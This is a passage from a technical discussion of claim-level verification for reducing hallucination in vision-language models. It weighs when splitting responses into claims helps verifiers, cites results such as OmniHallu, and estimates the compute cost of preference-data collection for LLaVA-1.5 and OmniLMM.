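Splitting helps the weak verifier because the smaller questions are much easier for it. The strong verifier improves less, and the splitter's mistakes outweigh that improvement. In the last row, the verifier correctly judges every claim the splitter left intact, yet splitting still makes the result worse, and only a better splitter could change that.

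The case for splitting a response into claims is stronger for long descriptions. A verifier that judges two facts at once quite well may struggle with twenty, and a ranking can stay the same despite a few wrong verdicts. Splitting is therefore most likely to help when responses are long, the verifier has trouble judging them whole, and most claims make sense separately. It is least likely to help with a short answer whose meaning depends on how its parts fit together.

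The best size for a claim may also depend on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that text verifiers performed best on claims of a different size from those a fixed splitter produced. It therefore uses a small trained component, with 4.73 million parameters, that adjusts how finely to split claims for a given verifier. A pipeline for images could similarly keep "A man in a red jacket" as one claim if its verifier handles such phrases reliably.

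Recent results for images suggest that splitting responses into claims can still help larger verifiers. The *OmniHallu* system by Yang and colleagues combines GPT-4.1 with two open models of more than 70 billion parameters. Removing the splitting step lowered its macro-F1 on image descriptions, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and accurate claims, from 82.95 to 75.02. Removing the vote among several models lowered it less, to 77.64. The descriptions were short, with an average of 4.2 claims.

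However, the benchmark scores verdicts on individual claims, which favors claim-based systems, so the result doesn't show that splitting would rank whole responses better. No published study seems to have used the strongest verifiers of late 2026 to compare how well the two methods rank long image descriptions. Better verifiers would make whole-response scoring more competitive, but better language models would also make fewer errors when splitting responses into claims, so either method could gain on the other.

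### What the extra questions cost

Data collection for LLaVA-1.5 took 48 hours, eight times as long as training. For OmniLMM, collection took 50 hours and training took 8. The four rounds used 16,000 prompts in total, so collection for LLaVA-1.5 took about 11 seconds per prompt, including the time to generate the responses, on a machine with eight A100 processors.

The number of questions for the verifier is

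prompts × responses per prompt × claims per response

With ten responses per prompt and eleven claims per response, 16,000 prompts would produce 1.76 million questions for the verifier. The splitter would also process 160,000 responses, and the model that writes the questions would process 160,000 lists of claims. Whole-response scoring with two grading prompts would need 320,000 verifier calls. The difference in computing time is smaller than the difference in the number of calls, because each grading call generates a written justification, while a claim question needs only the probabilities for the first word of the answer.

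A pipeline could avoid some of this work by storing each verdict and reusing it when the same claim appears again, since responses to the same image often repeat claims such as "There is a man". A shared claim would then also affect both responses in a pair equally. RLAIF-V keeps at most two pairs, or four responses, per prompt, so if it samples ten responses, it discards the scores of at least six. Scoring responses one at a time and stopping once there are enough usable pairs would avoid many questions, though the length filter might then have too few pairs to choose from.

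The small trained verifier in Yang and colleagues' system also cuts calls to the larger models by 66% with little loss of accuracy, because the system uses the verifier's verdict alone when its confidence is above 0.85.

Several models can also share the same preference pairs, which avoids collecting new verdicts for each one. Yu and colleagues used the pairs from OmniLMM's first round to train two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and two models from MiniCPM-V, a family of small open vision-language models. Hallucination fell in these models too, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM.
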